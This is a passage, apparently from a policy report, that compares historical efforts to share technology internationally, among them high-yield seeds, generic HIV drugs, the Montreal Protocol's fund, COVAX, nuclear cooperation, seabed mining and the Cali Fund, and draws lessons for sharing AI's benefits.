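Workers would also lose the leverage that labourers had in 1830, when farmers whose haystacks were burned still had to hire them for the next harvest. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, argues that workers will need political and bargaining power to get their share of AI's gains, even if AI creates new tasks for them. Workers in today's democracies at least already have the vote, which the labourers did not gain by rioting.

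Rural electricity is a closer guide for places that lack AI because nobody will pay for the wires. A cooperative in Malawi could borrow to bring power and the internet to its members, much as one in Minnesota might have done in 1936. It would have to buy its AI from someone else, as the American cooperatives bought their power, so it would need a long contract at a price it could afford. It would also need a lender willing to wait as long for repayment as the US Treasury was, and Malawi's government can't borrow at anything like American rates.

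The loans in the 1930s were repaid because electricity helped farmers produce more milk and crops, which people bought. A dressmaker who uses AI to find customers abroad could repay a loan in the same way. But if a machine can make the dresses for less, a connection won't earn her the money to pay for it, and she will need a grant or another source of income.

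## Technologies that were shared across borders: seeds, HIV medicines and ozone-safe chemicals

Countries too poor to pay for AI, even by borrowing, would need help from abroad. Foreign governments, charities and companies have supplied technology on a huge scale before. Three cases usually count as successes: the high-yield seeds of the Green Revolution, medicines for HIV, and the chemicals that replaced the ones destroying the ozone layer.

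### Seeds that farmers could copy

In 1960 donors set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) treats this as the start of a new kind of crop breeding. The institute's scientists were soon making over 2,500 crosses between rice plants a year, while India's entire national programme had been making a few dozen. A sister centre for maize and wheat followed in Mexico in 1967. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and several governments' aid agencies paid for both centres. They wanted to prevent famine, and they also feared peasant revolutions in Asia and Latin America during the Cold War.

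The breeders produced short, stiff-stemmed wheat and rice that put more of their energy into grain and stayed upright when heavily fertilised. The centres gave the seeds to any country that wanted them. Farmers could sow part of their harvest the next year or sell it to neighbours, so the seeds spread without royalties or much help from governments. India released two of the Mexican wheats in 1965. By 1977–78 the new varieties covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

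Gollin and colleagues estimated the gains in two steps. First, within each of 90 developing countries, they compared crops that had received improved varieties with crops that had not. This largely removes the effects of events such as a drought or a new road, which affect most crops in a country. They then weighted the gains by what each country grew beforehand. If new varieties raise rice and wheat yields by 50% and leave other crops unchanged, a country where rice and wheat make up 80% of the harvest gains 40%, and one where they make up 20% gains 10%. They compared such countries to estimate how the seeds affected incomes.

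They found that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the seeds had arrived ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the world would have lost about $83 trillion of output by then. The network of research centres now has fifteen members and spends almost $1 billion a year. Fifty years of spending at that rate would come to less than a thousandth of the lost output.

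The yield estimate is more certain than the income estimate, which would be too high if countries that grew rice and wheat also had other advantages. But even a tenth of the estimated gain would be more than a hundred times the cost.

Much of Africa gained late, although another centre opened in Nigeria in 1967. Many African farmers depended on sorghum, millet or cassava, which researchers in rich countries had mostly ignored. Breeders of these crops had to do much of the early work that had been done decades before for wheat, rice and maize. Improved varieties of sorghum and millet didn't appear in any number until the 1980s, and those of most root crops came later still. Cassava and sorghum yields also rose less once the new varieties arrived. The short wheats and rices did best with irrigation and fertiliser, which fewer African farmers had. Speakers of neglected languages may likewise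 wait longer for good AI.

### HIV medicines: a low price and then a buyer

Combinations of drugs that stop HIV from multiplying came into use in rich countries in 1996, and private companies held the patents. One three-drug combination cost $10,400 a year in the US, according to The Scientist's *Pressure for cheaper AIDS drugs increases*. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the same combination to governments for $600 a year and to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). Cipla could make the copies legally because until 2005 India granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself.

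The patent owners resisted. i-Base, which publishes information on HIV treatment, carried a report that GlaxoSmithKline had warned Cipla not to sell a copy of one of GlaxoSmithKline's pills in Ghana and Uganda, where it claimed patent rights. The five big producers were offering African states discounts of up to 85%. The full discount would have cut the price of the $10,400 combination to $1,560, more than four times what Cipla was asking MSF to pay.

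In November 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted the Doha Declaration, which said that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. It confirmed that a government could issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer copy a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Such licences were little use to countries with no drug factories, because WTO rules required medicines made under them to go mainly to the country that issued the licence. Members agreed on an exception in August 2003, but countries have rarely used it. The declaration probably helped more by making it safer for governments to import Indian copies and by giving patent owners a reason to offer better terms.

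The low price wasn't enough, because a government that spent $20 a year per person on health couldn't pay $600 for one patient's pills. MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001) explained that any developing country's government could buy any quantity at that price. Yet two years later Cipla said it would move production to other medicines for lack of demand, according to The Advocate's *Indian generic drug maker to shift production from anti-HIV drugs* (2003).

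Two large buyers changed that. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pools money from governments and private donors, began work in 2002. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, and promised $15 billion over five years. PEPFAR at first bought mainly brand-name drugs, but in 2004 the US medicines regulator set up a procedure for approving generic ones for the programme. Manufacturers could then expect large orders every year, which made it worth building factories. Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India* reported that Cipla had cut the price of its three-in-one pill from $280 to $140 a year, while the patented versions cost about $700. By 2018 most of the newer combinations cost less than $100 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, according to UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021).

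Treating the 29 million people in developing countries who now take HIV medicines would cost about $300 billion a year at the 2001 American price, but costs $2.9 billion at $100 per person.

### How the patent pool works

Copying medicines became harder after India began granting patents on the medicines themselves in 2005. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, gets patent owners to allow copying. A company licenses a medicine to the pool and lists the countries where generic versions may be sold. The pool then offers the same terms to any suitable manufacturer, which must meet an international quality standard and, under some licences, pay a small royalty. The manufacturer may also combine medicines from different owners in a single pill. Without the pool, it would have to negotiate with each owner separately, and any owner could block the pill by refusing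 to license its medicine.

The patent owner gives up little, because few patients in the listed countries could have paid its usual price, and it keeps its monopoly in rich countries. The pool can also make generic versions available years sooner. Dolutegravir is now part of the standard treatment. The company behind it licensed the drug to the pool in 2014, less than a year after American regulators approved it. In 2017, generic makers launched a daily pill containing dolutegravir, priced at about $75 a year.

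But the owner decides which countries are on the list, so middle-income countries with many patients and some money often miss out. The latest example is lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. Its developer, Gilead, licensed it directly to generic makers instead of going through the pool. From 2027 it should cost $40 per person per year in eligible lower-income countries. Gilead left Brazil out of the licence, even though Brazil took part in the trials. UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) reports that Brazil is considering a compulsory licence.

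### The cost of waiting, and of stopping

At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 people in poorer countries were on HIV treatment. The figures below come from UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026). For years before 2025, the number treated is the agency's estimate of people living with HIV multiplied by the share on treatment.

| Year | People on treatment worldwide | Share of people with HIV | AIDS-related deaths |
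|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.8 million | 24% | 1.3 million |
| 2015 | 16.9 million | 47% | 940,000 |
| 2020 | 26.5 million | 68% | 720,000 |
| 2024 | 31.3 million | 77% | 600,000 |
| 2025 | 32.1 million | 78% | 570,000 |

Dawn's report said three million people died in 2003 for lack of these drugs. Later estimates for that period are closer to two million a year, but they still imply that more than ten million people died of AIDS between 1996 and 2003. Cheap pills in 1996 would have saved a great many of them, though not all, since many had never been tested and lived far from a clinic.

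HIV treatment lasts for life, so someone has to keep paying for it. International aid for HIV fell from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, the lowest in nearly two decades. The number of people on treatment still rose by 2.7%, compared with about 4% a year before, because governments moved their own money to keep patients supplied. But in 62 countries with early data, the number of people taking medicines to prevent infection dropped by 38% in a year. A 2026 survey of community groups in 47 countries found that they had halved their support for people with HIV.

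UNAIDS depends on donors, so it has a reason to warn of harm, but it also says the full damage won't be visible for some years. By November 2026, HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries were $4.3 billion short of what they needed, according to Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026). But UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir by October, up from about 6,000 in March. The agency thinks 20 million people need preventive medicines of some kind.

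### A treaty that made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols around the world until scientists found that they destroyed the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. A CFC molecule does the same damage wherever someone releases it. Rich countries therefore couldn't protect their people from skin cancer and cataracts if China and India built hundreds of millions of refrigerators that used CFCs.

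Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty set deadlines for cutting the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, and members tightened the deadlines several times. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how developing countries received about ten extra years to comply. Rich countries had to stop using the main CFCs by the end of 1995, with minor exceptions, and developing countries by 2010.

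Developing countries still had to pay for the switch, and China and India wouldn't join without help. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Under *Article 10* of the treaty, the Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needed $1 million of new equipment and would then save $200,000 on materials, the Fund would pay $800,000. The list of eligible costs in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* includes patents and royalties, retraining, and closing a plant early. So the companies that held the new technology could sell it at a profit, and the Fund paid for it. Developing countries had asked for technology on non-commercial terms, but rich countries promised only "fair and most favourable conditions".

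Rich members divide the Fund's costs according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Developing and rich countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the Fund's executive committee, so neither group can outvote the other.

The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped selling the chemicals to non-members and stopped buying non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member could avoid the ban on its exports by proving that it followed the treaty's rules.

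Suppose switching chemicals costs a country 10 a year and refrigerator exports earn it 20. If treaty members buy a quarter of those exports, staying out loses the country 5 a year, which is less than the cost of switching, so it stays out. Joining pays only once members buy more than half. If the Fund covers 8 of the 10, joining pays once members buy more than a tenth. Each new member also makes it more expensive for the rest to stay out.

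By 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The OECD acknowledges that the effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from that of other factors. Brack, who studied the rules, found that negotiators later disagreed about their main purpose. Some had wanted to attract members, while others had mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Many firms also replaced CFCs faster and at lower cost than anyone had forecast, after American industry had warned that substitutes would be slow and expensive. A treaty that demanded greater sacrifices might have needed much harsher penalties.

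The Fund started with $240 million for 1991–93, including $80 million added for China and India. It received $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. By May 1997 the Fund had allocated 26% of the money to China, according to *International Environment*, a report by the US General Accounting Office. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* puts total grants at $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, which is less than donors gave for HIV in 2025 alone.

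Members have phased out 99.5% of the substances that deplete ozone, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They are now cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

Donors have become less generous in this phase. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, but nearly half of that was money the Fund had left over. An expert panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The leftover money suggests that slow spending was part of the problem.

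The extra ten years caused problems for some of the countries they were supposed to help. In 1997 African governments complained about imports of used refrigerators that ran on CFCs, because the refrigerators' owners would depend on an outdated chemical just as the world stopped making it.

### What the three cases had in common

| | Seeds | HIV medicines | Ozone-safe chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
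| Who held the technology | Public research centres | Drug companies | Mostly chemical companies |
| Who paid | Foundations and aid agencies | Donors and patients' own governments | Rich members of the treaty |
| What the givers gained | Less risk of famine and revolution | Goodwill and control of an epidemic | Protection for their own people, and sales of substitutes |
| How long it took | 12 years from release to two-thirds of South Asia's wheat land | About 20 years from effective treatment to half of people with HIV | 23 years from the treaty to developing countries' deadline for CFCs |
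| Who waited or missed out | Farmers who grew other crops, many of them in Africa | Millions who died first, and some middle-income countries | Countries left with old equipment |

People who want to share AI often cite four conditions for success: the technology is cheap to copy, donors gain something, a trusted buyer pays, and countries that stay out are penalised. Only the gain for donors was clearly present in all three cases. Seeds needed no bulk buyer, because farmers multiplied them for free. Ozone-safe chemicals weren't especially cheap to copy, but the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund could pay for the patents. Only the Protocol penalised countries that stayed out, although the threat of compulsory licences put some pressure on drug companies.

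When funding stops, farmers still have their seeds and converted factories can keep using ozone-safe chemicals, but HIV patients need more pills the next month. Sharing AI could resemble either situation, depending on what donors provide.

| | Is it cheap to copy? | Does the giver gain? | Is there a trusted buyer? | Is there a penalty for staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI access | Yes for open-weight models, but running them costs money | Often, in customers and allies | Not yet | Suppliers can cut off users, but users can't punish suppliers |
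| AI profits | No | Rarely | Existing aid funds could handle the money | None |
| Compute | No | Sometimes, but security concerns pull the other way | Only on a small scale | Export controls on buyers, and nothing for suppliers that don't share |

**AI access** comes closest to meeting the conditions. Open-weight models put pressure on prices much as Cipla's pills did, and a clinic that has downloaded one can keep using it after a donor leaves, if it can pay for a computer and electricity. Closed models are harder to copy than medicines, because a patent has to describe the invention and eventually expires, whereas an AI company can keep its model and methods secret indefinitely. A patent pool for AI would therefore achieve little unless companies also shared their know-how, a problem that arose with COVID-19 vaccines too.

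A subscription to a closed model, like lifelong HIV treatment, has to be paid for continually, so a buyer would need funding it could count on for many years. The $3 billion fund that Guterres requested could work like the Global Fund, buying in bulk for schools and clinics and checking quality. International buyers get lower average prices for standard HIV treatment than countries that buy for themselves, according to UNAIDS data. Because AI models change every few months, while a pill stays the same for years, a contract should specify a level of performance, such as accuracy in the languages patients speak, and let suppliers compete to provide it.

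**AI profits** meet the fewest conditions. Gilead can license lenacapavir to Kenya and still sell it at full price in the US, but a company that gives away a billion dollars loses that money. The giver also benefits less directly than with ozone, where converting refrigerators in China protected people in Ohio. The shared danger of cyberattacks could justify paying for defences abroad, but would hardly justify a worldwide dividend.

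The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties wouldn't be easy to use for sharing AI profits either. They worked because the countries that had to change wanted to trade with members. Sharing AI's gains would require change from the US, China and a few companies, and only a large coalition of buyers could hurt them by refusing to trade.

**Compute** is the least like a seed, because a chip that one laboratory is using isn't available to another. A pool could still act as a trusted buyer and rent time for researchers in many countries. Access to chips is the one area of AI where penalties already exist, since the US restricts who can buy the best ones. Such restrictions could be made fairer by following the Montreal Protocol, which set out in advance what every country had to do to keep trading, let non-members qualify by following the rules, and covered poorer members' extra costs. A country that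 can't buy American chips today has no comparable right to buy them, even if it follows safety rules carefully.

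## Sharing that fell short: COVID-19 vaccines, nuclear energy, the deep seabed and genetic data

Seeds, HIV medicines and ozone-safe chemicals eventually reached most of the people who needed them. Four other promises to share did worse, and each broke down at a different step. A global pool for buying COVID-19 vaccines had contracts but was among the last buyers to receive doses. States that gave up the right to nuclear weapons got less peaceful nuclear technology than they had hoped. The country that most wanted to mine the deep seabed stayed out of the treaty that would have required it to share. Companies that profit from genetic data have mostly ignored a request to pay for it.

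### The queue for vaccines

In April 2020, when nobody knew which COVID-19 vaccines would work, the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine-funding bodies, Gavi and CEPI, started COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries would pay for their own doses and donors would pay for 92 poorer countries. All members would receive doses at about the same rate until each had enough for 20% of its people. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

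COVAX offered rich countries insurance. Suppose each candidate vaccine has a one in five chance of working, independently of the others. A country that orders one will probably get nothing, while a pool that orders ten has an 89% chance of at least one success. But Britain signed contracts for seven vaccines by itself, which on these odds gave it a 79% chance of at least one success, and it didn't have to share the first doses. Rich countries, which COVAX most needed as paying members, therefore had the least need to join. In December 2020 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, calculated that countries with 14% of the world's people had bought 53% of the most promising vaccines.

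COVAX also had arrangements for nearly 2 billion doses by then, but they didn't give it priority for early doses. Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, and the first COVAX shipment reached Ghana eleven weeks later. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections rose at home, India halted most vaccine exports. The institute had supplied COVAX with 28 million doses, and COVAX had expected up to 90 million more in March and April. The institute's deliveries to COVAX didn't resume until November.

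By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered about 900 million doses, or 45% of its target. Many were surplus doses from rich countries, and these often arrived close to their expiry date. In December alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason.

Rich countries can fairly argue that their advance contracts paid for trials and factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so everyone got vaccines sooner. That justifies the contracts but not the order of delivery. By the summer of 2021, rich countries were vaccinating healthy young adults while many nurses in Africa were still waiting for a first dose.

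Researchers have estimated in two ways how many lives wider sharing of vaccines would have saved. Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London modelled every country meeting WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021, and estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived. Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick modelled sharing the existing doses equally. More people in rich countries would have died because those countries would have had fewer doses, but the team still estimated a net saving of 1.3 million lives. Both figures depend on uncertain death counts in countries that record few of their deaths, and both assume that health services could have given the extra injections.

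### The patent waiver and the pandemic treaty

India and South Africa had proposed another remedy in October 2020, asking the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights, including trade secrets, on everything used against COVID-19. The US supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but several European governments resisted. The WTO's decision of June 2022 covered only vaccine patents. For five years, it lets developing countries export any amount of the vaccines they make under compulsory licences.

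No country is known to have used the waiver. Campaigners blame its narrow terms and the twenty-month delay, while drug companies say it shows that patents were never the obstacle. The timing supports the campaigners up to a point, because the Serum Institute had already stopped making its vaccine in December 2021, with about 200 million doses unsold. But the companies are right that a patent waiver wouldn't have produced many doses quickly, because manufacturers lacked know-how more than permission. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet Afrigen, a South African company working without Moderna's help, took until early 2022 to make a laboratory-scale copy of Moderna's vaccine.

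Governments then tried to settle the terms before the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produce them, and would donate at least half of that share. A fixed share of current production would have solved COVAX's problem of waiting in line for doses.

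The details belong in an annex that governments haven't finished, and countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), the African Group and the European Union each proposed a system with legally binding contracts, but they disagree about who should hold the samples and data, and about when a company that uses them starts to owe something. They also haven't settled whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms, in which case WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that September's talks ended without consensus and that some delegates saw no reason to rush. In November, member states promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's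 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

A country with a new virus has something to bargain with until it publishes the genetic sequence, after which any company can use the sequence to design a vaccine. Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccines. The dispute led to a separate arrangement for pandemic influenza in 2011. Manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network now together pay about $28 million a year, and many have signed contracts to supply vaccines or other products in a pandemic. But withholding samples also delays protection for everyone, including the country that withholds them.

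### Nuclear technology in return for inspection

The first plan to share nuclear technology was the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from mining uranium to making bomb-grade fuel. It would license peaceful uses, inspect every country and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The US would scrap its bombs once the controls were working.

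The Soviet Union wanted the US to scrap its bombs first, which meant the Americans would give up their monopoly before seeing whether inspections worked. Baruch's order would have had the Soviets open their territory and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Neither government trusted the other to follow through if it went first, and the plan failed in the UN. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

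In his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers keep their weapons but give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would lend it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it never became the central supplier he described, because the US and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly. The US signed agreements with dozens of countries and provided many of them with research reactors.

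India used some of this help to make a nuclear explosive. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the US supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful explosion.

By then the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, had put the exchange on firmer terms. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and states that can help are supposed to do so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

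The half of the bargain that limits weapons has worked fairly well. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The sharing half has produced useful but modest results. IAEA projects have brought radiotherapy machines to hospitals, bred hardier crops and helped wipe out the tsetse fly on Zanzibar's Unguja island by releasing sterilised males. The agency's technical cooperation fund aims to collect roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each of some 150 countries and territories. Most members pay into the fund, but doing so is voluntary, whereas they must pay their share of inspection costs.

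Poor countries never got cheap nuclear electricity. Only about thirty countries generate nuclear power, and Africa's sole working nuclear power station is in South Africa, which bought it from French companies before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main reason is that a large reactor is too expensive for a small economy and too big for its grid. But suppliers also became more cautious. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Many developing countries thought this took back part of what the treaty had promised them. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, allowing it to buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons.

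Political scientists disagree about how much peaceful nuclear help contributed to weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements and found that countries with more of them were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they also faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for IAEA projects related to nuclear fuel. In 2017 Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes hadn't been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts scrutiny, and a country that pursues a bomb risks losing its foreign fuel supplies.

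Fuhrmann's correlation probably overstates the effect of peaceful nuclear help, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for such help. The three findings are compatible if the effect depends on the kind of help. A radiotherapy machine does not bring a country closer to a bomb, a power reactor that runs on imported fuel under inspection brings it slightly closer, and a plant for extracting plutonium brings it much closer.

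Eisenhower's idea returned in a smaller form. In 2019 the IAEA took delivery of fuel for a uranium bank in Kazakhstan, which it had set up with about $150 million from governments and the investor Warren Buffett. If politics interrupts a country's supply and it can't buy fuel elsewhere, it can buy from the bank, provided it has kept to its inspection agreement. The bank makes it harder for a supplier to use fuel as a threat, but it doesn't make nuclear power cheaper.

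### The treaty for the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps of nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the "common heritage of mankind". The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned that phrase into detailed obligations.

Anyone who wanted to mine had to apply to a new body, the International Seabed Authority, and offer it two sites of similar value. The Authority would license one and reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. A licensed company had to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market, and member states had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. A licensed company could pay the Authority either 5% of the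 value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller charge plus part of its profits.

These terms were stronger than any that have been proposed for sharing the benefits of AI between countries, but they wouldn't have made poor countries rich. A mine that sold $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Divided equally among 150 developing countries, that comes to about $330,000 each at first and $800,000 later. It would have taken dozens of mines to make much difference.

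The US, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention. President Ronald Reagan's administration objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and the weight given to American votes. By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries. Their system for sharing mining revenue would not have included the countries with the money and machines to mine.

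They therefore accepted a new agreement in 1994. It dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. It also replaced the fixed payment rates with a principle that charges should be similar to those for mining on land. Most rich countries then joined. The US signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention. Nobody has yet mined the international seabed commercially.

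The reserved sites survived but haven't worked quite as Pardo's supporters imagined. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, obtained exploration rights to reserved sites through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Small states without their own ships can earn something this way, but most of the profit would go to the company's shareholders.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company applied within days. The application doesn't require the Authority's approval or any payment to the Authority. The Authority objects that the seabed's status as common heritage binds every country, while the US says it isn't bound by a convention it never ratified. The 1980 law once included a tax of less than 1% of the metals' value, which Congress set aside for sharing under a future treaty,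 but the tax expired after ten years.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, has since certified the company's exploration application. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes a case that conservation groups filed on 30 September, accusing NOAA of withholding documents from the public. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Other companies have followed, and the areas claimed under American law now rival the Authority's own licences in size, as The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026)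 reported in October. (The leases in Tomassoni (2026), *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, are a separate matter, because they cover American waters, where the common heritage rule never applied.)

The US never made a promise about sharing the deep seabed, so it hasn't broken one. The developing countries gave up most of what they had won so that the US would join the treaty, but it stayed out.

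### An almost empty fund

Researchers publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in free online databases. A company can use a sequence from a Peruvian plant to develop a face cream without going to Peru or asking for permission there. In 2024 members of the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to create a fund that such companies can pay into, and the Cali Fund opened in February 2025.

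The fund asks companies in industries such as medicines, cosmetics and plant breeding for 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. The designers suggested the fund might raise $1 billion a year, which is 0.1% of $1 trillion in revenue.

By October 2026 the Cali Fund had raised $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from two British companies and a Belgian one, and two more companies had pledged another $3,571. TierraViva AI, a start-up, made the first payment, of $1,000. Its head, Paul Oldham, had taken part in the early research for the fund, according to Devex's *The problem with zombie funds*. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, made the first pledge but had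 paid nothing by the time TierraViva gave, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*.

The fund has no government money to fall back on, because its founders meant it to run on company contributions instead of aid. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. This is the collective action problem of the two states and the common fund, with thousands of companies in place of the two states. No country rewards companies for paying or penalises them for refusing, and one campaigner says no parliament is considering doing so.

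Companies also have more specific complaints. They want to know how the fund will spend their money, and they worry about paying twice. A company that contributes is supposed to get a certificate showing that it has met its obligations, but a national government might ignore the certificate and demand its own payment. The drug industry's international federation also says the scheme overlaps with existing laws and misunderstands how researchers use genetic data. Some of these complaints are reasonable, but they can't explain why contributions are so close to zero, because companies that disliked only the details would presumably have offered smaller sums or attached conditions.

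Governments discussed the fund again in October 2026 at COP17, the convention's conference in Armenia, and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president's draft decision on the fund, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the rates "indicative" and sets up a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. It lets the fund issue certificates in the meantime but leaves their legal effect to be decided later.

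The draft is much more precise about who gets the money. Half would go to governments of developing countries and of countries moving to a market economy. Of that half, 70% would be divided according to how much biodiversity each country has, 20% would be split equally and 10% would favour poorer countries. The other half would go to indigenous peoples and local communities. But the fund could not pay anything out before the 2028 conference unless it first reached $150 million, which would take about 35,000 years at the rate money came in during its first twenty months.

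WHO's influenza arrangement raises far more than the Cali Fund, and from a single industry, partly because manufacturers want continuing access to the virus samples and WHO's laboratories. Companies asked to pay into the Cali Fund already have access to the genetic data they would be paying for.

### What went wrong in each case

| | Scarcity | Security risk | Payment | When governments set the terms | Step that failed |
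|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Severe for about a year | Low, but governments feared for their own people | Voluntary | Before anyone knew which vaccines would work | Delivery |
| Nuclear energy | Few states could supply it | High | Recipients bought most of it, and aid was voluntary | After five states had the bomb | Supply of the most sensitive technology, and affordable power |
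| Deep seabed | Few could afford to mine | Low at first, but now part of the rivalry over minerals | Compulsory for members | Before any mining | Getting the leading states to join |
| Genetic data | None, since anyone can copy it | Low for most data | Voluntary | After companies were already using the data | Payment |

The seabed case complicates the argument for getting companies and governments to commit early. Diplomats agreed on binding terms decades before there was any profit to share, as supporters of a windfall clause recommend. It didn't work because the likely miners were free to stay out. An early promise helps only if those who eventually profit have made it. COVAX also began early, but its richest members could make separate deals at any time.

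### Which of these failures AI could repeat

Efforts to share AI's benefits are most likely to fail in the way the Cali Fund did, because AI developers are in a similar position to the users of genetic data. They trained their models on text and images that were mostly free to download. They have already copied much of this material, and the people who made it can't take it back. A voluntary fund that asked AI companies for 0.1% of their revenue would give each of them the same excuse Landry described. But a handful of developers earn most of the revenue from leading models, so two or three governments could make payment compulsory on nearly all of that revenue. Users of genetic data are scattered across many more industries and countries. A charge on total AI revenue would also avoid disputes over which company used whose data.

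AI developers give away large sums when they can choose how to spend them, as OpenAI's foundation and the pledges by Anthropic's founders show. The Cali Fund instead asks companies that use genetic data to hand money to a committee of governments and communities. AI companies would probably find such an arrangement as unattractive as those companies do.

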